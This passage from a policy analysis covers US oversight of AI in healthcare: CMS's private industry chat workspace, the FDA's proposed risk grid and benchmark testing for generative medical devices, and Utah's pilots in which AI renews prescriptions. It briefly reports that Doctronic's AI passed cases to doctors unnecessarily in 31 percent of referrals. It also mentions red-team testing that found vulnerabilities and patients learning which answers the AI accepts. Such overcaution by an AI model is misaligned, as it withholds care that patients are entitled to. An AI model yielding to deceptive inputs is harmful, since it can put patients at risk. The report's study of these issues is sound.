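In his March remarks on patients' distrust, Oz said that nobody had shown older people how AI would improve their lives, and that they saw it as a tool for marketing or for solving hospitals' problems. Better explanations might help, but some distrust is reasonable. Healthcare Dive reported on research from early 2026 in which OpenAI's consumer health tool often underestimated how urgent a case was, and failed to send patients to the emergency room for problems as serious as impending respiratory failure. CMS would build more trust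 by publishing how often such tools are wrong than by promoting them.

### The office in charge and its private chat room

Gleason's Office of Health Technology and Products runs most of this work. Its duties include Medicare.gov, the provider directory and identity services, according to a Federal Register notice (2026). Jamison (2026) explains in *CMS Establishes Office of Health Technology & Products* that CMS's chief information officer, Patrick Newbold, keeps control of cybersecurity and agency-wide computing.

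One group in the office both tests data-sharing technology and develops CMS's rules on it. Officials who have seen a system fail will probably write better rules. But the companies that take part in the tests gain a good deal of influence over the rules.

The KFF Health News investigation, also published by CBS News as *AI, tech leaders are lobbying Trump health officials* (2026), shows how close these relationships are. Its reporters reviewed thousands of messages from a workspace that officials opened in August 2025 on the messaging service Slack. Gleason welcomed the members, who included people from the health-tracking ring maker Oura, the data company Palantir and the investment firm 8VC. CMS officials have mentioned the workspace at industry conferences, but the agency never announced it through formal regulatory channels.

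In February 2026, a CMS adviser used the workspace to invite companies to an FDA meeting on chatbots for patients, describing it as a chance to "help FDA shape future guidance". At least 35 industry organizations attended. The meeting was not on the FDA's public calendar, and the public was not invited. HHS staff also promised companies that the App Library would bring them new users. Legal experts told the reporters that the workspace resembled a federal advisory panel, which by law would have to operate in public.

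Gleason replied that the program is "an open, voluntary technical collaboration" and that CMS will continue to work with patients, providers and others. CMS declined to answer several questions about the workspace, including whether it was legal. The FDA did not respond.

Gleason's reply is convincing for much of the work such a workspace would do. Engineers at hundreds of companies need somewhere to settle the details of FHIR and identity checks, and a public hearing would be a poor place to do it. The February meeting is harder to defend, because it concerned how the FDA should regulate products that the participants sell. The FDA's discussion paper gave everyone else a chance to comment, but it came out in August, six months after the companies had made their case. John Whyte of the AMA told the reporters that some of the tools "just aren't ready for primetime" and that there was too little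 data about how they work and use patients' information. CMS could have heard that objection in February if it had opened the meeting to doctors and patients. It could also have published a record of the meeting for the older people whose trust it wants.

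## How does the FDA propose to judge generative AI devices?

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. In the FDA announcement, Michelle Tarver, who heads the agency's device center, called it the start of "a transparent process". The paper covers only software that the law treats as a medical device, which excludes much of the health software patients use.

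### When software counts as a device

Software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, as the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains. A program that only transcribes a doctor's notes would probably escape FDA oversight, but the same program could come under it if the company added a feature that suggests diagnoses. A general chatbot can answer a question about chest pain without FDA review if its maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment, but a startup that sells an app for those purposes needs the FDA's permission, even if the app runs on the same model.

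In January 2026 the FDA updated its guidance on general wellness products and on decision support, the two main ways for health software to avoid review. Under the wellness guidance, a company may sell a wristband that estimates blood pressure if it presents the number as wellness information and does not claim that the wristband detects or treats high blood pressure. An app that uses the same number to recommend a dose of medicine is a device.

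For decision support, the FDA considers whether the software supports or replaces a professional's judgment and whether the professional can review the basis for its advice, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Software that analyzes medical images doesn't qualify.

Generative AI makes both conditions harder to apply. A chatbot for doctors might begin by listing treatments and, ten messages later, tell the doctor which one to order. It can also write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, so a doctor who has read the explanation has not necessarily reviewed the basis for the answer.

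Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that developers still cannot tell from the FDA's discussion paper whether a particular function is a device. For many companies, this question has the largest financial consequences, because the answer determines whether they need any of the evidence the FDA describes.

### Why the current review fits badly

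Most AI devices the FDA has authorized do one fixed job. Software that checks brain scans for bleeding, for example, takes one kind of input and gives one of two answers. Its maker can run it on a thousand scans that experts have labeled, count the errors, and expect similar results in hospitals with similar patients and scanners.

A device that converses with patients has no such list of inputs. Even if a patient could answer each question in only five ways, a conversation of ten questions could take nearly 10 million paths. The device may also answer the same question differently on two occasions. According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA concedes in the discussion paper that methods built for "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit such devices.

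Generative devices also change more often. The company may adjust its instructions to the model, the documents the model draws on or the filters on its answers, and the supplier of the underlying model may replace it. Test results from March may therefore not apply to the version patients use in June.

More than 96 percent of AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The American Hospital Association has complained to the FDA that this process limits how many uses a company can seek approval for at a time, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The limit matters little for a device that reads scans, but it is a harder constraint for a conversational device, which may do dozens of different things.

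Few generative devices have been through the process so far. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites an exception, a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Its design is cautious, with a language model handling the conversation, a fixed protocol governing the medical part, and a clinician supervising.

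At the CTA event, Abramson, whose office wrote the discussion paper, predicted a new "evidentiary standard" because of this "square peg and round hole" problem, Fierce Healthcare reported. He also asked companies to tell the FDA what it had right and wrong. But two weeks earlier, Covington's lawyers had seen no sign in the paper of a separate standard for generative AI, only familiar kinds of testing under new names.

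These readings conflict less than they seem to. Congress wrote the legal tests for authorizing a device, and the FDA can't replace them alone. It has much more freedom to decide which studies satisfy those tests, which is most likely what Abramson was talking about. But he spoke with much more certainty than the FDA's official position supports. Officially, the paper proposes no policy and sets no expectations about evidence.

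### Two measures of risk

The FDA would first place each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts and has four levels. The function can provide information without recommending anything, direct someone toward an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act entirely on its own. The other axis measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

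The FDA's examples, which Innolitics describes, show that software can be risky even if it only gives information. Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on poison ivy ranks as low risk, while advice on adjusting insulin, or on whether chest pain calls for a trip to the emergency room, ranks as high risk. The risk also varies among software that acts without a doctor. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat would pose less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

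Several refinements would make the grid harder to game. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a recommendation would not make it count as less directive. The FDA would judge a chatbot on whole, realistic conversations, since a chatbot may start with general facts and drift into telling the patient what to do. The agency is also considering a higher risk rating for tools that patients use, because people without medical training are less able to spot a mistake (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). It would count unnecessary alarm as a harm, so a tool that sent everyone to the emergency room would not look safe.

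Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The grid uses independence in place of probability, on the assumption that errors are more likely to reach patients when fewer people check the output. This is a rough substitute, because an advisory tool that is often wrong and very persuasive could hurt more people than an autonomous one that rarely errs. The grid can indicate how much evidence to ask for, but testing is needed to find out how often the device is wrong.

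The FDA has also not set specific requirements for each region of the grid. Covington notes that the paper doesn't explain how the grid relates to the existing low, moderate and high risk classes, or how much testing devices in each region would need.

### Benchmarks, then clinical confirmation

The company would provide evidence in two stages, which the FDA calls a competency-based approach. It would first test the device on benchmarks, which are large sets of standard test cases, without involving patients. It would then confirm that the device works in conditions closer to real care. In both stages the company would have to test the product it intends to sell, and good scores for the underlying model would not be enough.

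Innolitics lists ten areas for the benchmarks, three of which concern safety. A company would use the areas that fit its product's purpose and risk. For the blood-pressure app, testers might play a patient who mentions dizziness, then a fall, and measure how long the app takes to tell the patient to get help. They would try to trick or pressure the app into giving advice outside its purpose, but it would also fail if it refused too many ordinary questions. They would also check whether it expresses uncertainty when the evidence is disputed.

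Four areas cover clinical skill, including knowledge of guidelines and drug interactions, asking the right follow-up questions, calculating doses, and explaining things clearly. For example, the app should adjust doses for weak kidneys and question a blood pressure reading of 1,300 over 80. Two more areas cover consistency, one when someone rewords a question and the other across patients with different accents, dialects or levels of literacy. The last area applies to agents, which should detect when another program returns an error and stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

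The company would set the passing score in advance, and the graders would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer. A grader could be a language model, which would make it affordable to grade tens of thousands of answers. But two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, in which case the grader would mark the device's wrong answers as correct. Innolitics, which sells this kind of testing, accepts that human experts should check a sample of the grades.

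The FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks have weaknesses. The questions may have been in a model's training data, the best models may all score near the maximum, and the cases may not resemble real patients. The FDA is therefore considering whether independent organizations could maintain the test sets. Reviewers could compare products directly on a shared test set if its questions stayed secret.

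For clinical confirmation, the FDA describes five methods, in order of increasing rigor and exposure of patients:

- The company runs the device on records of past patients.
- The device works alongside real care, but nobody treating the patient sees its output. The FDA calls this shadow deployment.
- Trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
- Clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
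- Researchers follow patients who use the device, in some cases in a randomized trial.

The last method would not always be necessary. For answers with no single correct version, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". A panel of experts will usually set a higher bar than the median clinician. A device that only matched the median clinician might fall short of CMS's better-than-today standard, unless it reached patients who would otherwise have waited or gone without care.

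Deciding how many cases to test is harder, and the FDA asked commenters for help with it. If the app talked to 300 actors without a dangerous error, that would show with 95 percent confidence only that its rate of such errors is below about 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations without a dangerous error. Benchmarks can cover that many cases more cheaply than most studies with actors or patients, so evidence on rare dangers will come largely from artificial cases.

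Lenz finds the proposal less novel, because she sees benchmarking and clinical confirmation as essentially what device makers already call verification (checking that a product meets its specification) and validation (checking that it serves its users' needs). She also points out that a company must specify what its device should do before it can set a passing score, and that the paper doesn't discuss how to write such a specification for a device whose answers vary.

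### Three hypothetical tools

The table applies the approach to three invented products. The last column is an estimate because the FDA has set no requirements for particular positions on the grid.

| Tool | How independently it acts | Harm from a wrong output | What its maker would probably have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that recommends drugstore creams for mild rashes | Directs the patient | Usually limited | It recognizes warning signs such as fever with a spreading rash, stays within skin complaints, and gives sound advice on past cases |
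| The blood-pressure app, telling the patient what dose to take next | Directs the patient | Potentially severe | It calculates doses correctly, catches drug interactions and gives consistent answers; then a period of shadow deployment and probably a study with patients |
| An agent that changes the dose and sends the prescription to the pharmacy | Acts by itself | Potentially severe | Everything the app must show, plus safe handling of failed or duplicate orders; then a study with patients, perhaps randomized, and close monitoring |

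The rash chatbot would have the easiest path, but its worst error is reassuring someone whose rash is the first sign of a serious infection. Its maker would therefore need to test it heavily on rare emergencies, even though most of its work is harmless.

The blood-pressure app and the prescribing agent are closer in risk than their places on the grid suggest. The app only gives advice, but no clinician checks the dose in either case, and many patients will follow that advice. The FDA is considering a higher rating for patient-facing tools, which would narrow the gap between the two on the grid.

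If the app advised a doctor instead of the patient, it might qualify as decision support and need no FDA review, even though the software and its errors would be the same. This gives companies a strong reason to put a doctor between the software and the patient. How much patients benefit depends on how carefully the doctor checks the software's advice.

### The comparison with medical training

Carlton likened the benchmarks to a medical degree and clinical confirmation to residency, new doctors' years of supervised practice. The FDA drew on the same idea. Innolitics reports that the agency cites several recent medical journal articles, including Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel's proposal for licensing AI. The comparison answers the objection that benchmarks can't cover every case. Nobody tests medical students on every patient they might meet, and the public accepts a well-chosen sample of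 questions followed by supervised work.

Examiners can learn more about a person than about a model from a sample of questions, though. A student who can explain how three heart drugs interact can almost certainly add up a daily dose. Language models have a less predictable mix of strengths and weaknesses, and one that handles a difficult case may get it wrong when someone rewords it. The FDA's tests with reworded questions address this, but only for the variations that somebody thought to include.

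The second half of the comparison, between clinical confirmation and residency, is weaker. US residents treat patients for at least three years and take on more responsibility as their supervisors come to trust them. A device could complete clinical confirmation using old records and shadow deployment, without influencing any patient's care. That is more like a student observing on a ward than a resident. Only a study in which patients or clinicians act on the device's output comes close to residency, and the FDA would not require one for every device.

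The analogy with doctors also fails once a device is in use. A device may change abruptly whenever its supplier updates the model, which doesn't happen to a doctor. A flaw in a popular device can also reach every user in the same week, whereas a doctor's bad habit harms only some of that doctor's own patients. One advantage of software is that a company can repeat the entire exam on its device every night, which no hospital could do with its staff.

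A medical license also makes its holder accountable, since a state board can revoke it and an injured patient can sue the holder. Software can't bear responsibility in that way, so the responsibility has to fall on the company, the clinic or the doctor. The AMA objected to the underlying idea in November 2026, distinguishing AI as a tool for health care from the practice of medicine. The FDA agrees with the AMA in one respect, because it would authorize a device for stated uses, while a medical license permits its holder to practice very broadly.

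### Monitoring after release

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A company might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for gradual changes in performance. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do part of the supervising.

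Innolitics argues strongly for this trade. A study before release tests one version on one group of patients, and its cost can bankrupt a small company before the company earns anything. Monitoring continues for as long as people use the product and can catch failures that nobody predicted. The firm makes its money by helping companies through FDA review and has promoted the idea since 2024, but its argument about changing software is sound, because a large study of a version that no longer exists does little to protect patients.

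Still, monitoring finds harm only after it has reached patients, and only if somebody looks for it. The trade therefore makes more sense for the chatbot for rashes than for the prescribing agent, whose mistakes could put people in hospital before anyone first reviews its conversations. It also relies on a company to collect evidence against a product it is making money from. Independent reviewers would help if the company didn't choose them.

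Lenz doubts that the FDA will follow through. The agency's guidance on new kinds of devices already allows data collected after release to fill some gaps, but in her experience officials have been reluctant to rely on it. She adds that some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers, which the paper does not address. The FDA is trying something similar on a small scale in TEMPO, a pilot linked to ACCESS, in which selected companies may supply certain devices before authorization while they collect data on how patients fare.

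Depending on the risk, the FDA might let a company simply document an update, or might require authorization first. An intermediate option is a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA approves in advance the kinds of change a company may make and the tests each must pass. Such a plan works less well for changes the company doesn't make itself. If the blood-pressure app runs on another company's model, that supplier could alter the model without telling the app's maker. Contracts can require notice, and Innolitics has proposed rerunning a standard test every night to detect unannounced changes.

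The FDA also wants to know more about the models. Developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, such as where the training data came from and how the model fails on medical questions, and device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), compares this to how a gel capsule maker can show the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug company that buys the capsules. A filing would not authorize the model for any medical use. The FDA admits that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and a large AI company that earns little from medical devices may well not file.

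### What the commenters wanted

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

Matching oversight to risk had broad support. The AMA asked for risk-based rules that protect patients and leave room for responsible innovation. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the grid "a meaningful conceptual advance" but wanted the FDA to refine it and to keep software that isn't legally a device out of it. The Chamber, which represents device makers and AI model developers, among others, warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful tools and discourage investment.

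ATA Action, the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, also endorsed the grid. Its most important request is that the FDA judge a device's benefits and risks against the care a patient would realistically get without it, which in many rural and poor areas means a wait of several months or no care at all, according to Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*. This is close to CMS's better-than-today standard and has the same weakness where access to care varies. The FDA could limit the authorized use to patients without timely access to care, but it would have trouble enforcing that limit on an app.

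Responsibility was more contentious. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers, not doctors, responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, because developers are best placed to evaluate them. ATA Action also called for manufacturers to be accountable. The argument is persuasive for how a device behaves, since a small clinic can't test a language model, but weaker for errors that arise from local use, such as a hospital connecting the device to incomplete medication lists.

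Some companies want to provide less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards, but companies' views on monitoring could prevent this. In an earlier FDA consultation on AI devices, patients asked for stronger reporting after release and medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, while device companies opposed new requirements, MedTech Dive reported. CTA, which hosted the September event, has also asked the FDA for guidance specific to generative AI without "burdensome regulatory mandates", even though it acknowledged that few protocols exist for who should monitor these tools and how. If monitoring is to replace some of the evidence before release, it has to be compulsory, because otherwise the FDA might not get the later evidence it needs to make up the difference.

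At an industry conference in Boston on 20 October, the day after comments closed, US and UK regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. The FDA has said the paper will inform future guidance. Reuter's report in early November still described the policy as one the agency planned to develop.

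Guidance on generative AI devices could take years. Covington notes that the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance years later. In the meantime the agency made policy one product at a time, and it accepted the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorized them. If it does the same with generative AI, companies will learn how much evidence it wants from its decisions on the first few devices, well before it issues any guidance.

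## What are states testing when they let AI act without a doctor?

While the FDA works on its guidance, Utah is running a live test of AI that renews prescriptions. Carlton pointed to state pilots like this one as a way to evaluate AI with riskier functions. Utah eventually wants the AI to send renewals to pharmacies by itself, but the state's published results all come from a first phase in which a doctor approves every renewal.

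### How a state waives its own rules

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a company may do something that a state rule would otherwise block. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), the office can relax a rule only if the agency that regulates the field also signs the agreement. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. Each agreement must name the rule it relaxes, limit how the company may use the product, and list safeguards and reporting duties. A trial may initially last up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, by a year each time. The office must audit the company during the trial and can end it at any time for any reason.

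The office had already used this power for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers and for software that helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, but prescribing attracted far more attention.

In practice, a waiver is mostly a promise not to punish. Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, signed its agreement with Utah in October 2025. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title. The licensing division promises not to treat the AI's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice. It also agrees not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on those renewals, as long as the doctor has no direct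 contact with the patient.

That second promise is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which tells patients that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched". A patient can still sue the doctor whose name is on the renewal, but the state has given up much of its power to discipline that doctor for letting their name be used.

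Utah can't waive federal law, and its agreements leave privacy law and patients' right to sue in place. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, said in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) that such pilots raise several federal questions, including whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA review and whether federal law reserves prescribing for licensed humans. The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal program, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The test can therefore go ahead, but the product's legality remains unsettled, and the FDA could change its position.

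### Renewing a prescription with Doctronic

The system went live in January 2026. It may renew a licensed clinician's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The original list had 192 entries, including common drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol, asthma, depression and birth control, and some vitamins. It left out injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. The office later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a potentially habit-forming sedative in some headache pills.

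Suppose the 72-year-old woman with high blood pressure lives in Utah and has run out of lisinopril, a common drug for it. She creates a free account, and Doctronic must tell her that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data and where she can complain. She proves her identity through a service such as CLEAR or ID.me, then uploads a photo of her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks that the name on the label matches hers and reads the drug and dose.

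Doctronic next looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a national network with records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. The AI then asks her why she takes lisinopril, whether it is working, and whether she has side effects, allergies, new illnesses or other medicines. It also asks whether she has had the blood tests her treatment calls for. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it recommends renewal. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

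The AI must pass the case to a doctor in several situations:

- Surescripts shows a newer prescription, for example with a different dose.
- The case falls outside the guidelines or is too complex.
- The information conflicts.
- Her condition suggests that the drug may be causing a problem.
- She asks for a human, which she can do at any point.

### Three phases of checking

Under the original agreement, doctors would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. In the second phase, the AI would send renewals for the next 1,000 patients directly to pharmacies, and doctors would review all of them afterwards. In the third, doctors would review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10 percent sample already in the second phase, which would be much less review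 than Doctronic agreed to.

The office has since made the first step harder. Each group of medicines now moves to the second phase separately, after 250 renewals in that group, and only with the office's approval. This is an improvement because good results on allergy pills can no longer help antidepressants qualify for the next phase. But even after 250 renewals without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2 percent.

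The agreement also lists what Doctronic will measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing score. The office therefore has wide discretion over when the AI may start acting alone.

Doctronic must file monthly reports that include the number of requests its AI approved and denied, how often doctors agreed with the AI, complaints, and a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm to a patient "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who ends up in hospital may never tell Doctronic, so some harm will go unreported.

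The agreement has no clause on insurance, but the office now tells the public that companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or insure themselves, before they enroll a patient. Self-insurance protects an injured patient only if the company has enough money to pay, which a startup may not have.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the other 9 percent. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases. In 97 percent of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors found renewal appropriate.

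Doctors agreed with the AI in 69 percent of the cases it passed on and thought it was overly cautious in the other 31 percent. The office welcomed the caution and wrote that it was not "rushing" to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more.

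Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended about 72 renewals, and roughly two of those satisfied neither doctor. It sent the other 28 to a doctor, about nine of them unnecessarily. The state published only percentages, so readers can't tell whether they describe 100 cases or several hundred. The state could easily publish the counts, since Doctronic has to report them every month.

The 97 percent figure is also biased in the AI's favor. The second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate of agreement but never lower it. A second doctor would probably have objected to some of the renewals that the first accepted.

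Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The comparison would be useful if two doctors had judged the same cases independently, but the slides contain no figures.

A more basic problem is that the doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information its AI had gathered. If the woman forgot to mention that she had fainted the week before, the AI and the doctor could both approve her lisinopril, and the case would count as agreement. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which could address the conflict of interest, but the evaluators would also need patients' medical records or a separate interview to find missing information.

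The pilot has no control group either. Its results can show that the AI usually reaches the same conclusion as a doctor who sees the same facts, but not whether patients miss fewer doses, have better blood pressure or suffer more or less harm than people who renew the usual way. The office acknowledges that people who choose an AI service may differ from other patients. It could learn much more by randomly offering some applicants the AI and others the usual route, then comparing their health and how long they went without medicine.

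About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

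Doctronic's application relied on an earlier study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which its AI and the doctor chose the same leading diagnosis in 81 percent of cases and matching treatment in 99.2 percent. Both of the company's chief executives co-wrote the study. Diagnosing and treating urgent-care patients is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

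### The medical board's objection

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that a refill is a chance to adjust a dose, notice side effects and stop a drug that no longer works, so patients who renew without a proper assessment could stay on the wrong treatment for years.

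The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the board's role is advisory. It also criticized the board for acting outside a public meeting. The two sides have since set up a working group that reviews new proposals.

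The state's reply was convincing about the risk to patients in April, but it gave little reason to think the later phases would be safe. The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents doctors of internal medicine, made that point in June, arguing that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently. The ACP accepted that doctors were checking renewals for the time being, but objected to the plan to end those checks.

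Drug Topics (2026), a trade magazine, quoted pharmacists' objection that Doctronic can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, while a pharmacist can. The AI can ask for readings from a home cuff, but the patient must have one and use it properly.

### How much of the record the AI needs

Critics also objected that Doctronic could renew prescriptions without seeing a patient's full medical record. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring the record but decided against it. Doctronic must recommend that patients share their records or book a free video visit, and ask those who decline why.

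The office's best argument was that ordinary care often falls short of the standard critics wanted for AI. Doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. Most states, including Utah, let pharmacists give emergency refills based on past prescriptions alone. A strict rule would also exclude many of the people the pilot might help most, since by one estimate 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

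But the office conceded that a full record matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. It answered that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine lab monitoring. That is doubtful, because the list included metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memo itself calls kidney tests relevant. The memo also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners have current lab results on file, and that those on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. These safeguards are sensible, but they undercut the claim that the list had already dealt with the problem.

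The office and Doctronic both cite an estimate that links failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 US deaths a year. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30 percent of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions. Easier renewals could plausibly save lives, but nobody has yet shown that this pilot reduces missed doses or deaths.

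### Security and liability

An outside security team tried to make Doctronic misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities. The office replied that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard limits prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. This is reassuring about honest patients who want lisinopril, but less so about people who lie to get a drug or have learned online which answers the AI accepts. Identity checks and Surescripts would stop some of these people, and the pharmacist might stop others.

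Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, argued in a medical journal that the contract was unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if its errors injured patients. The company's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. It now says its agreements prohibit companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Mello has joined Utah's advisory group on AI in health care.

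She was also concerned about "scope creep", in which a company changes an approved tool without the same scrutiny. Pavelle described the first drug list as "very conservative" and hopes to add injectable drugs, including GLP-1 drugs for diabetes, once the company has shown the system is safe.

### From refills to first prescriptions

Utah has already moved beyond refills. In autumn 2026 it authorized Nolla Health to diagnose acne in adults and write first prescriptions for creams and gels. The AI reviews photos of the patient's face and their answers to set questions, then chooses from approved treatments. It may not prescribe pills or treat severe acne or pregnant patients.

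Doctors will approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI will prescribe by itself and a doctor will check its decisions daily, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. The state's conditions are stricter than Doctronic's in some ways. For pilots that start new treatment, doctors must agree with the AI at least 95 percent of the time before it can act alone, and the AI must not have missed any case that should have stopped it. Doctronic's 91 percent agreement on first review would not have met the 95 percent requirement. A company must report severe harm within 24 hours and return to full review by doctors.

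Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations in real cases. But prescribing acne creams is a low-risk test of autonomy, and a good result would be weak evidence that AI could safely adjust a heart drug.

Legion Health has an agreement to renew psychiatric medicines, although not antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or other controlled drugs. Its AI must hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidal thinking, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. August AI will also handle refills, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise programs, but neither had started by early October. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's experiment, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Officials told the medical board that they had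 about 40 more proposals to evaluate.

None of these refill pilots allows the AI to change a dose. The blood-pressure app that calculates a new dose would therefore need a new agreement, even in Utah. CMS also can't use the renewal results to judge the app, because keeping a patient on a drug that a doctor chose is a much easier decision than choosing a different one.

### Other states and the push for national standards

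Texas, Arizona and Delaware have also created sandboxes, according to Hooper Lundy. Pavelle also named Wyoming and said Doctronic had talked to regulators in Arizona. A sandbox lets a state waive rules, but having one doesn't mean the state has let AI prescribe. Hooper Lundy expects that disputes like the one with Utah's medical board could recur in the other states, where it is unclear who oversees clinical AI.

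Illinois, by contrast, enacted a law in August 2025 that prohibits AI from conducting therapy or making mental health treatment decisions by itself. Therapists may still use it for office work.

A company that wants to operate nationally therefore faces different rules in each state. Randi Seigel, a lawyer at Manatt, explains in *Who oversees digital health?* (Horowitz, 2026) that one state's law can't overrule another's, so health systems often have to satisfy several states' laws at once. CMS wants to relieve this burden with the national standards in its November roadmap.

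The federal government has limited power to impose such standards. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers get waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years. A waiver could help with the federal questions Gerke raised, but a company would still need each state's permission to prescribe.

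National rules would also force a choice between states that disagree. Letting AI renew prescriptions everywhere would override states that want a doctor to decide, and requiring a doctor's approval everywhere would end Utah's test before it produced the evidence CMS needs. For now, CMS would gain more from national reporting standards than from national permission for AI to renew prescriptions, because reporting standards would let it combine results from different states' pilots.

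In its slides for the medical board, Utah outlined one possible way to split oversight between the FDA and the states. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, and the state would supervise a "digital residency" and discipline the AI afterwards, much as it does with doctors. This is one of four ideas officials want to examine, and it would let each state decide how much supervision the AI needs.

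## How does the ACCESS model pay for technology-supported care?

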